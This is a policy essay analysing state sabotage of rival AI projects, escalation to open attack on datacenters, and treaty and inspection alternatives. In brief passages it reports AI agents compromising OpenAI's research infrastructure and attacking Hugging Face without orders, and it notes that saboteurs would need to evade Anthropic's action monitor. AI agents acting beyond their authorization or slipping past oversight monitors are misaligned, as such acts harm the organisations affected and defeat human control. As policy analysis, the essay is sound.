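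Events at OpenAI over the summer also show how easily an attacker could mistake an unrelated slowdown for the effect of its own sabotage. The company's use of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, fell sharply after 20 July. OpenAI had discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, so it temporarily shut down a service that training relied on and restored it with many new restrictions. A foreign agency that had secretly tampered with OpenAI's code in early July would have seen the slowdown it hoped for, even if its tampering had done nothing.

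An attacker could settle some of these doubts by staying inside the network and reading internal messages. But each visit risks discovery, and the attacker may be spying through the same access it used for sabotage. Once engineers find and close that access, the attacker can no longer see inside the network, just when it most needs to. *Against racing to AGI* expects AI-driven improvements in monitoring to make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible, which could leave deterrence dependent on missiles alone. Anthropic already uses an automated monitor that checks every action by its research agents before the action takes effect. The company built the monitor to catch dangerous AI behavior, but a saboteur working through those agents would also have to get past it.

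### Whether to wait, repeat or escalate

Suppose a saboteur thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its attack worked. It waits three months, and the rival releases no new model. The chance of this was 90 percent if the attack worked, but still 60 percent if it failed, because developers often keep their best models to themselves. For example, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it hadn't released by early November. The lack of a release should therefore raise the saboteur's confidence only from 50 to 60 percent.

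If the attack failed and the saboteur keeps waiting, the recursion continues. If the saboteur attacks again, it risks discovery and may hit a rival that has already given up the project, punishing it for doing what it was supposed to do. If the saboteur escalates to an open attack, it gives up secrecy and invites retaliation, perhaps to stop a project it had already disabled.

Abecassis argues for gradual escalation partly because trying milder methods shows whether stronger ones are needed. This works only if the attacker can see what the milder methods did. The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* also depends on this, since states are supposed to consider the next step when the previous one falters.

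Even if the rival's project halted completely, the attacker could not be sure why. The rival may have yielded to the threat, in which case the attacker should stop attacking. But it may instead be repairing the damage, and a pause would give it time to finish. Arnold argues that when missing a threat could endanger a country's survival, governments come under pressure to act before they understand the situation clearly. After an inconclusive attack, the same fear would push the attacker toward assuming that the attack had failed.

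### Threats that need transparency to win transparency

Inspections would answer many of these questions, but Abecassis's circularity objection applies here, because a state needs inspections to know what to threaten, and the threat is supposed to secure the inspections. His way out is to threaten targets with no clear link to dangerous AI. But a coerced government has a strong motive to mislead inspectors, and Abecassis thinks transparency obtained by such coercion would need "the utmost scrutiny" before anyone could trust it.

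The problem isn't completely circular, because espionage gives a state some visibility to start with. The state could base a crude threat on crude signs and offer to replace it with a more precise one if the rival admits inspectors. An innocent rival might well accept, because poor visibility would otherwise leave it facing the 46 percent yearly chance of a false alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that states won't rush to set up verification without a strong reason, and that deterrence gives them one.

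For this to work, the innocent rival has to know that it is in danger. It could learn this from an announced threat but not from hidden attacks, because it would put the resulting failures down to its own mistakes. Inspectors who can confirm that no recursion is under way may also learn how the project works and where it is vulnerable, which would help a government planning sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors could one day report only whether a project complies, but they call the idea speculative. If China already sees American projects better than the United States sees China's, as Arnold believes, China has less to gain from exchanging inspections.

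### Whether ambiguity and dialogue are enough

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. They point out that laws rely on words such as "reasonable" and still constrain behavior. They agree that a threat tied to a term as empty as "AGI" wouldn't shape a rival's expectations, but they think governments could start with a somewhat ambiguous line and sharpen it by discussing how they would respond to particular developments. If a recursion proved too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, states with good verification could agree on an earlier one.

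Ambiguity could make a rival cautious. A developer that doesn't know whether 30 percent or 60 percent of its research at AL4 would bring an attack may stay well below both. But the saboteur still has to decide whether this month's evidence justifies an attack. A word like "reasonable" is workable in law partly because a court hears both sides, can demand documents and usually rules after the event. A saboteur judges its own case in secret, relies on stolen evidence and has to decide before the event. Hendrycks and Khoja's other example, the unclear point at which a cyberattack on American infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, doesn't address this problem, because a power outage would be obvious even if the threshold for retaliation was unclear.

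Dialogue would help more. Governments could agree, for instance, that a developer crosses the line when AI designs a new model at AL5, with no human in the loop. That would give them a shared definition, but somebody would still have to measure whether a developer had crossed the line. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, finds that empirical information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to keep publishing their measures. If a rising score could lead to sabotage, they would have a reason to publish less or to classify more of their research as supervised, and foreign governments would lose some of the only evidence they can get without spying.

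## How quickly covert sabotage gives way to open attack

A state that waits for better evidence, or for a hidden attack to take effect, may run out of time during a recursion. Iran's opponents had years to try covert methods against its nuclear program before they bombed it, but an AI project might go from crossing a red line to superintelligence in less than a year. While the state waits, the victim may also find the intruder, or either side may decide that the other is about to attack openly.

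### Five months before the first open step

Suppose a government does nothing until its rival begins a recursion. Its spies need two months to learn where the important work happens, and its hackers or recruited insiders need two more to gain access. It then sabotages the project and takes another month to judge the effect. If the sabotage failed, the recursion has been running for five months before the government first acts openly. These durations are only illustrative.

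Let R be the length of the recursion in months, and h the number of months of preparation the government completed before the rival crossed the line. The time left for open attack is

R + h − 5

| Length of recursion | No preparation (h = 0) | Spying and access complete (h = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7 months | 11 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 5 months |
| 3 months | None | 2 months |
| 2 weeks | None | None |

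If the recursion took three months, a government that started spying when its rival crossed the red line would still be judging its first hidden attack two months after the recursion ended. To leave even one month for open attack, it would have to start spying three months before the rival crossed the line.

Spying and breaking into systems do no damage, and agencies routinely do both, so starting them early doesn't mean starting sabotage early. But a victim that finds the intruders can't tell whether they are about to use their access or are holding it in reserve. American officials considered the Chinese hackers in American ports and utilities a threat even though the hackers hadn't disrupted anything.

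The formula doesn't account for how far the recursion progresses in the meantime. Successful sabotage gives the attacker more time. With the 31-day delay from the earlier example, a three-month recursion takes about four months. But research continues at full speed until the sabotage starts. At the tenfold pace that Hendrycks and his co-authors suppose, a rival would make 40 months of ordinary progress during the four months the attacker spent on spying and getting in. A government that believed this figure would have a strong reason to skip those slow steps.

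### How long a recursion might last

Hendrycks and Khoja write that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time for rivals to disrupt it. Delaney also has months to years in mind. He reasons that if progress were much slower, the United States might never get a decisive lead, and if it were much faster, China might not notice in time. He thinks a sudden jump would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

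Abecassis of MIRI takes the other side of this dispute. Hendrycks and Khoja put his view at "days to weeks", but his own wording is looser. He writes that others find it plausible that a recursion could go too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Arnold doubts that espionage and sabotage could work during what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a fast takeoff, which would take minutes, hours or days.

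Nobody has observed a recursion, so all of these are guesses. Anthropic's automation index gives the slower view some support, because its steep rise in 2026 still took months, which would have given an attentive rival time to prepare. But the index covers only the period before recursion, and progress could speed up once no human has to check the work.

Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, there may not be enough time to try covert sabotage before open attack. A three-month recursion falls within their range of "months to years", but in the example that is too short for an unprepared government to finish even one covert attack and check the result. Only a recursion that lasts most of a year leaves enough time for a failed attempt, a second try and then an open attack.

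Hendrycks and Khoja's fallback, an earlier red line, would help. In the example, drawing the line six months earlier would turn a two-month shortfall into four months to spare. But an earlier line is closer to ordinary research, so more alarms would be false.

More time isn't necessarily safer, either. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents conflicting views on this. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long, uncertain period before artificial general intelligence arrives, because states that can't judge each other's abilities assume the worst. She compares it to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous, since developers in a hurry neglect safety and security.

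Kreps's argument for speed assumes that governments can follow each other's progress reasonably well. Covert sabotage would undermine that assumption by giving developers a reason to hide their work. A slow approach to a recursion would give saboteurs time to use mild methods, but it would also give both governments more time to misread what they found.

### What discovery does to the schedule

The victim can end the covert phase by finding the intruder. Suppose a saboteur has a 20 percent chance of being discovered in each month it spends inside a network. The chance that it is still hidden after three months is 0.8³, or about 51 percent. After six months it is 26 percent, and after a year 7 percent. A saboteur may therefore be discovered before a long recursion ends.

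One discovery also tends to lead to others, as it did at ByteDance. A saboteur with several ways into a network has to expect that a victim who finds one will find the rest, so it may use all the others at once before the victim closes them. It would then be making its largest and most conspicuous attack when the victim was watching most closely.

Once the victim has closed those routes, the saboteur will look for whatever the victim hasn't protected. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a defense with gaps may be worth little, because the attacker can choose where to strike. The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare* reports that most datacenters have strong security on the ground but can't ward off air strikes by a state, and that governments protect oil refineries and desalination plants first. Better computer security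 alone would thus leave a determined attacker with mainly physical options.

A saboteur that has lost its access can deny everything and try again later, or give up, rather than bomb anything. Trying again is harder under time pressure. An agency can rebuild access it loses two years before a recursion, but probably can't if the loss comes during a three-month recursion.

### The fear that the other side will strike first

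Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects its rival to attack if the rival thinks that side is close to superintelligence. Each side also expects to lose if attacked, so it concludes that it should attack first, and it knows the other is reasoning the same way. Brundage warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent.

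Fear of being attacked is a weaker reason to strike first here than in a nuclear crisis. A nuclear first strike might destroy the missiles that would otherwise hit the attacker. Bombing a datacenter leaves the rival's missiles and most of its hackers intact, so it doesn't protect the attacker's own datacenters, and it gives the rival a reason to hit them. Striking first helps only if it permanently ends the rival's project, or if the rival's AI is itself the weapon the attacker fears. The second condition has become easier to imagine since AI agents attacked Hugging Face without orders.

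A frightened state could instead try to reduce its rival's offensive capabilities before the rival uses them, or even before it develops them. Mueller lists this among the ways to protect an AI project, and notes that between the United States and China it could lead to a major war. It would also take the conflict outside AI in a single step, one that the proposal's escalation ladder puts last.

### What a threat of heavy retaliation does

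Wildeford and Delaney argue that a rival may be able to deter the sabotage itself. They cite the 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration's statement of nuclear policy. In their reading, it declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders considering an attack on an American AI project would have to consider that possibility, and might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

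It isn't obvious which attacks would be damaging enough. A spoiled training run at a private company seems unlikely to qualify, but a regional power failure might. Mueller thinks that some attacks are certainly subtle or limited enough to carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, but that nobody can be sure beforehand where the threshold is.

A threat like this probably lengthens the covert phase at first, because it discourages open attack but does little to deter hidden attack. Mueller points out that a state confident of staying hidden is very hard to deter with retaliation. If the sabotage is discovered, a government that has publicly promised severe retaliation must carry it out or lose credibility, so the victim could launch the first open attack before the saboteur has decided to escalate. Mueller's own examples suggest this is less likely, since American and Russian leaders have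 often declined to follow through on explicit threats over the past decade.

Milder retaliation might not deter a state that is losing the race. If China were behind and sabotaged American AI, it might be content for the United States to sabotage Chinese AI to the same degree. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for the opponent's queen. He concludes that the leading state would have to threaten something worse than damage to its rival's AI sector. It would therefore have to threaten retaliation near the top of the escalation ladder even for attacks at the bottom.

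### Reasons to expect a slower escalation

States don't usually go to war over covert operations, and that record should count against any prediction that they soon will. Mueller observes that hostility between states has always been common but wars between them are rare, particularly in the past 80 years. He finds strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident, and he thinks leaders are generally unwilling to take large risks knowingly. Delaney points out that cyberattacks between rivals are already normal, which suggests that discovering one more wouldn't by itself cause a war.

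Open attack might also achieve too little to be worth its risks. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A government that only wants to stop one training run on one campus would need to hit far fewer targets. But a government that wants to stop a whole national effort for years may find that neither covert sabotage nor open attack would work, and continue with sabotage because it has no better option.

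Two tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, give this picture some support. In them, covert sabotage commonly settled into a pattern of steadily slowing both sides, though he calls this a limited sample.

A different game, described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), produced less reassuring results. It is a board game about the AI race, typically with four teams representing governments and other key actors. Its developers found that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". They also said this concern had been rising over time.

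RAND's exercises suggest that which of the two outcomes occurs may depend on whether officials expect a first-mover advantage. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes these exercises, in which participants considered how the American government should respond to the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Those who thought it would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' recommendations also depended on how much time they thought they had. An aggressive response needn't be an attack, but the case for MAIM rests on the same belief, that whoever gets there first gains a great deal.

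None of these exercises can show the rate at which real governments would escalate. Players don't lose real power stations or soldiers, which may make them bolder than real leaders, and they know the game will end. The designers also decide how well sabotage works. If the rules let sabotage slow a project but never stop it, a steady slowdown in the game is partly a product of the rules.

### Fifteen years in Iran

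In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear program, which they described as ongoing. Israel and the United States openly bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, 15 years after researchers identified Stuxnet.

If AI followed the same schedule, the covert phase would continue past the dates most current forecasts give for superintelligence. The gap between covert sabotage and open attack in Iran had causes besides the success of sabotage, including sanctions and the 2015 nuclear agreement. Enrichment was also slow, and inspectors could measure some of it, so Iran's opponents could try one hidden method, see what happened, and then try another, as the covert-first order requires.

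Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, which should have made open attack more tempting than it would be against the United States or China. For that reason, a covert campaign between nuclear powers might go on even longer. But fast AI development would shorten it, because a government that thinks its rival could finish in six months can't wait even one year, let alone as long as Iran's adversaries did.

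The open strikes of June 2025 didn't end the conflict either. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of February 2026, and AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026) reports that they killed its supreme leader and other top officials. Iran retaliated against targets that included datacenters.

### The first attacks on datacenters

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments. Iran's Revolutionary Guards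 claimed responsibility and said that the datacenters supported enemy intelligence activities.

Repairs were slow. According to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), one site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later. OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease at a huge datacenter complex planned in the Emirates, where it was to be the first tenant. According to Mint's *Decoded*, AWS said in September that it couldn't restore data stored only at two of the damaged facilities, although most customers had used backups to resume work in other regions.

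The damage to those buildings from one night of drone attacks thus lasted longer than the 31-day delay that the covert attack caused a developer in the earlier example. That difference could tempt a government in a hurry to attack openly. But most of Amazon's customers recovered by moving their work elsewhere, and an AI developer with spare chips and safe checkpoints might do the same.

In October, Ukrainian drones hit three datacenters owned by Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the attacks as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian datacenters. They disrupted email, payments and navigation. The sites housed three supercomputers with American Nvidia chips that Russia would find hard to replace. Mint reports that Ukraine then struck a datacenter that Sberbank, Russia's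 largest bank, was still building. The long-term effect on Russian AI is uncertain.

These attacks have made part of the argument about norms out of date. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that people considered missile attacks on datacenters unacceptable. Within about a year and a half, Iran, Russia and Ukraine had all attacked datacenters, and one of the countries hit has nuclear weapons. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told The News International that frequent attacks on datacenters are highly likely in future.

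However, no attacker gave a rival's progress toward superintelligence as its reason, and none escalated from tampering with a training run. Each attacked during a war that had started over something else. Open attacks on leading AI projects may be most likely to begin this way. Delaney thinks that Chinese attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, and Mueller expects that either side in such a war might attack the other's AI sector to weaken or coerce its opponent. Covert sabotage could then give way to open attack at any time, because neither side would wait for it to fail.

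### One estimate of the whole sequence

Delaney has put numbers on a version of the argument with the United States in the lead. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect that, he gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives another 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives

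0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

or about 25 percent.

The same figures imply a 42 percent chance that China carries out attacks this effective (0.7 × 0.6), and a 17 percent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down (0.42 × 0.4). The 17 percent includes the cases in which open attack is most likely to follow, but it isn't a probability of war, since the United States could refuse by carrying on in better-protected datacenters.

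Delaney says he treats the three premises as largely independent, though he doesn't strictly need to, because each later figure already assumes that the earlier premises hold. Dependence matters when somebody changes one of the figures. For example, Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate strongly. If American threats cut the chance of backing down from 60 to 30 percent and nothing else changed, the combined probability would fall to about 13 percent. If China also became half as likely to attack, it would fall to about 6 percent.

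Delaney's second premise may also make the total too low, because it requires attacks that cause a delay of six months. If the threat alone persuaded the United States not to race, China would have no reason to attack, and the premise would fail in the case where deterrence worked best. The datacenter strikes of 2026 may be another reason to raise his figure for this premise, which he had kept down partly because he thought governments would find it psychologically and institutionally hard to begin such attacks.

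### Whether the race or the order is to blame

Hendrycks and Khoja blame most of these dangers on the race to superintelligence, as they do the dangers of poor visibility. They write that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and don't cooperate. They also think a secretive race between heavily protected projects would cause panic.

They are right that the race brings time pressure, fear of a rival's victory and the temptation to strike first. The strength of these pressures depends on what leaders believe winning would bring. James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI, so there is less reason for extreme measures to stop a rival from developing it first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race and finds that shared dangers, such as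 losing control of AI or letting it spread, could create conditions for cooperation. A government persuaded by either argument would be in less of a hurry under any policy.

Trying covert sabotage first, however, introduces hidden intruders and the crises that begin when somebody finds them. Whether it makes open attack more or less likely overall depends on what governments would do without the covert option. Suppose 30 percent of worried governments would then attack openly and the rest would do nothing. If all the worried governments instead try sabotage first, and 20 percent of those attempts end in open attack, the risk falls from 30 to 20 percent. If only 10 percent would have attacked openly, the risk rises from 10 to 20 percent.

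Trying covert sabotage first therefore helps most when leaders are frightened enough to bomb, which is probably once a recursion has begun. By then, an unprepared government may have no time for sabotage. To have covert methods ready, it must break into its rival's systems earlier, when leaders are calmer and few would consider an open attack. If the rival discovered the break-in at that stage, the discovery could start a crisis that would not otherwise have happened.

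## Other ways to order or replace the threat

A government could avoid a crisis over hidden intruders by giving up covert operations. It could instead announce a limit and threaten to enforce it openly, negotiate inspections, or protect its own AI projects and leave its rival's alone. It could also keep its covert operations and tell the rival's leaders about them in private.

### Open warning before any force

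Under the treaty in Yudkowsky's 2023 op-ed, a country would know before starting a banned project that other countries might bomb its datacenter. Nobody would have to guess whether a failed training run was meant as a message. But a commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* complained that the op-ed left practical questions open, such as how governments would track chips and what they would do as dangerous AI came to need less computing power.

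David Abecassis of MIRI would move the red line to something easier to see than a recursion, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters. Few companies are involved in producing these chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Abecassis accepts that an earlier line would also delay some of AI's benefits.

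In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty with lines of this sort, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Signatories would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs, and monitor those above 10²². They would also move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into a monitored facility.

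The limit on clusters is meant to make illegal training too slow to be useful. An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them would reach the banned amount in

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or about two years. A cheat who managed to link 100 such clusters could do it in about a week. The draft therefore also provides for monitoring chip factories and sales, and restricts research into training across many sites.

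These lines are easier to define than a recursion, but a small cluster is hard to detect. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts the cost of 16 H100s' worth of hardware at roughly $500,000 in 2025. That is two eight-chip servers, too small to identify by satellite, so governments would have to trace the chips from the factory. Developers had also trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, over ten times the proposed limit on training. A government that enforced that limit now would be demanding that its rival stop something it already does, which is usually harder than deterring it from starting.

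The draft reduces the evidence a government needs. Signatories would assume that any unauthorized development above the limits was aimed at superintelligence, so they would have to prove only that a training run was too large, whatever the model was for. The drawback is that they would treat a large but harmless model as an attempt at superintelligence.

Under the draft's enforcement terms, a signatory has five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation. If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, others may restrict its trade and assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. They may use targeted cyber or military force only in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives. If they do, they must explain their reasons publicly and limit harm to others. They must also stop once the dangerous work stops, a commitment that an anonymous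 saboteur can't make.

An Executive Council would then review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any proactive decision. If one attacked the other, the Council would probably deadlock. The terms therefore work better for the two superpowers enforcing a ban on a third country than for either enforcing it on the other. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a variant of the treaty from If Anyone Builds It, has a 15-member council that decides by majority. Neither superpower could then block an inspection alone, though losing that veto might keep both from joining.

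Some critics expect countries outside the treaty to keep developing AI anyway. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter them. This is plausible while few companies make the chips, but less so if other countries learn to make their own.

Hendrycks and colleagues object to a moratorium that isn't backed by force. That objection doesn't apply to the MIRI draft, which is backed by force, so they and MIRI now disagree mainly about how much AI development to forbid and how much of the enforcement to do in secret.

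### Verification before threats

Hendrycks and colleagues favor relying more on verification as MAIM matures. Inspectors, or eventually AI systems, would check what a project was doing. Joint off-switches would let states halt a dangerous project without attacking it.

Inspections would greatly improve the evidence. In the earlier example, 49 of an intelligence agency's 65 alarms were false. Suppose inspectors follow up every alarm, recognize 95 percent of real recursions and wrongly accuse 1 percent of innocent projects. They would confirm about 15 real recursions and, on average, 0.5 false alarms. A confirmed alarm would be about 97 percent likely to be real, well above the 67 percent that justified an open strike in the same example.

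The MIRI draft would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but no more than 20 times a year in any one country. If each period in the example is a month, a project sets off an alarm about 0.8 times a year, so 20 inspections would cover roughly 25 projects. A country with dozens of AI campuses might use up its quota. The Council approves inspections by consensus, so the suspected state also has to consent, although a refusal would be informative.

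Using an off-switch by mistake would also do little harm. If the two sides paused a run for a week and found nothing wrong, engineers could resume from the last checkpoint without wondering whether somebody had tampered with it. The draft similarly would require on-site American and Chinese inspectors to approve any run above the monitoring threshold, and would let the treaty's technical body pause the run if the findings were alarming.

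A state that was behind might use the switch to catch up. A state that wanted to escape the switch could expel the inspectors or move the work to unmonitored chips. The other side would then need another way to stop the project, so verification only postpones the decision about whether to use force.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI are nearly indistinguishable, so inspectors would need access deep enough to expose a country's algorithms, training data and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" and agree on standards that would make military systems recognizable, such as requiring separate hardware for them. Such standards might calm fears about weapons, but they wouldn't reveal a recursion at a civilian laboratory.

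No government is publicly known to have inspected a rival's frontier AI project, and AI inspectors and joint off-switches remain proposals. By late 2026, the closest thing to a demonstration was METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic, a leading developer that had invited it. Anthropic let METR examine unreleased models but redacted the evidence METR found most informative, and it would presumably have shown a Chinese inspector less.

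MIRI cites older precedents from arms control, including cameras at nuclear sites and the missile-test data that the superpowers shared under the START I treaty. These show that rivals sometimes accept intrusive monitoring, but an inspector counting missiles doesn't have to work out what a chip is computing. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) argued for a treaty but acknowledged how hard it is to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Under MIRI's plan, the two governments would begin research on verification in the first stage and test methods together before signing a binding agreement. A recursion might begin before they finish.

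### Refusing to stay vulnerable

Wildeford and Delaney outline a strategy that rejects MAIM's central condition, that each side's projects remain open to attack. The United States would harden its AI projects, conceal how far they had progressed and commit in advance to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks firm agreement on red lines. It would also preserve the chance of a decisive American victory. They add that politicians may find it easier to defend than a settlement with China, which opponents could portray as giving in to blackmail.

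Hardening alone deters expensive attacks better than cheap ones, as Karl Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. An attacker that is sure of its target gains on average when

q > K ÷ B

where q is again the chance that the attack succeeds, K its cost and B the benefit of stopping the project. With the earlier figures, an open strike costs 60 and stopping the project is worth 100, so hardening has to push the strike's chance of success below 60 percent. Covert sabotage costs only 5, so hardening has to push its chance of success below 5 percent. Few developers could be that confident of keeping out a superpower's hackers and every disloyal employee.

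The threat of retaliation could cancel the attacker's expected gain from sabotage if the victim can identify the attacker. Suppose covert sabotage succeeds half the time, for an average net gain of 45. If the victim has a 20 percent chance of identifying the saboteur, it must threaten a loss of 225 to cancel that gain. With a 60 percent chance, a loss of 75 is enough. Better attribution therefore allows a milder and more believable threat. Mueller counts better attribution among the measures that help one approach without undermining the others.

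Concealment is harder to justify. It hides weak points from a saboteur, but it also prevents a rival from seeing that a project is harmless. Better security could also encourage sabotage. Mueller thinks China might be content to be a "fast follower" that lets the United States do the pioneering work and then makes better use of the results. In that case, China would want to steal American research, and sabotaging it would be counterproductive. If security stopped the theft, China would have more reason to consider sabotage.

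In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a reader who defended MAIM argued for nearly the opposite policy. States that value stability could agree to keep their chips concentrated and unfortified, and to disclose where the chips are and what they are being used for. Mueller doubts that the United States could easily make itself vulnerable on purpose, because its AI industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs mostly to private companies. Those companies might also resist paying for hardening, so the government could have trouble carrying out either policy.

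### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium and the Rideout strategy

Michael Mazarr of RAND also wants to end the vulnerability, but without seeking victory. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that MAIM reverses Cold War deterrence, in which each side's ability to retaliate after an attack kept the peace by making a first strike pointless. Under MAIM, both sides constantly threaten to strike first. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could block the attack, so the threat gives states a reason to get there sooner.

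He calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could about foreign AI, keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind, and make its AI industry and society more resilient. Resilience, the most important part, includes dispersing and defending AI facilities, protecting critical infrastructure, preparing for disasters and improving control of AI systems.

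Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly. If AI surpasses people in one field after another, and each advance takes years to turn into factories or weapons, there would be no single threshold at which one state gained permanent control. He expects the danger to come from a series of smaller emergencies, such as engineered diseases and AI systems that escape control, which attacking a rival's datacenters wouldn't prevent. He concedes that leaders who expected a sudden breakthrough might still attack, and that his conclusions would change if such a threshold did exist.

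The promise not to attack is the weakest of Mazarr's measures, because a state could break it through covert sabotage while appearing to keep it. The promise would reassure a developer only if the developer could tell sabotage from an ordinary fault. Mazarr's other measures conflict if both countries adopt them. Each would try to learn everything about the other's projects while hiding and dispersing its own, so both might end up knowing less.

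Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy likewise draws on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. The United States would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appeared, rather than try to win the race or slow it. It would put avoiding disaster first and preserve as many choices as possible for its future leaders.

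Resilience is attractive if nobody can predict how AI will develop, since the same preparations help in many futures. But neither RAND strategy gives a state a way to stop a rival's reckless project. If the rival loses control of a superintelligence, spare datacenters and protected power grids may not be enough to protect the state. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that building superintelligence creates tension between states under any policy, and a frightened government might abandon resilience and attack. That attack would at least be less likely to succeed against a resilient rival.

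### Covert action with a private explanation

A state could still use covert sabotage but explain it privately to the rival's leaders. Shortly after an attack, an official would admit responsibility, name the activity that prompted the attack and say what would make the attacks stop. To prove the claim, the official could mention a detail that only the attacker would know. The Chinese remarks in Geneva in 2024 show such a conversation is possible, though they came years after the first intrusions.

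If a government explains its sabotage privately to the rival's leaders, they avoid public pressure to retaliate, but they also have a confession, and their engineers know to look for an intruder. A government that expects to justify its attacks to the victim also has a reason to demand better evidence before ordering them.

An agreed channel would make the explanation faster and harder to fake. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House uses "super intelligence" as Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese statement refers to "AI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz,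 2026) reports that the White House said the next round of talks would take place by November.

Neither the US nor China had explained what counts as an incident, how the hotline would work or which agency would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Trump said that he and Xi had spent little time on AI and that they had spent most of that time on his new name for it.

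In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the U.S.-China AI dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. They were still setting up the alert channel. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) says the channel is intended for serious incidents involving each country's own models.

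Nothing announced so far indicates that the channel covers sabotage of AI projects. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts suggested that the channel might carry warnings about an AI agent breaking into foreign websites or an accidental cyberattack on a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution included deliberate attacks that use AI. Her category would cover sabotage by AI agents, but not sabotage by human hackers or a disloyal engineer.

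Even so, honest warnings about stray agents would help a victim of sabotage work out who was responsible. In the earlier example, a telltale trace left the victim only 46 percent sure that a state was responsible, because a stray agent was just as likely. If the owners of stray agents reported 90 percent of their agents' intrusions, a victim that received no report could be about 79 percent sure that a state was responsible.

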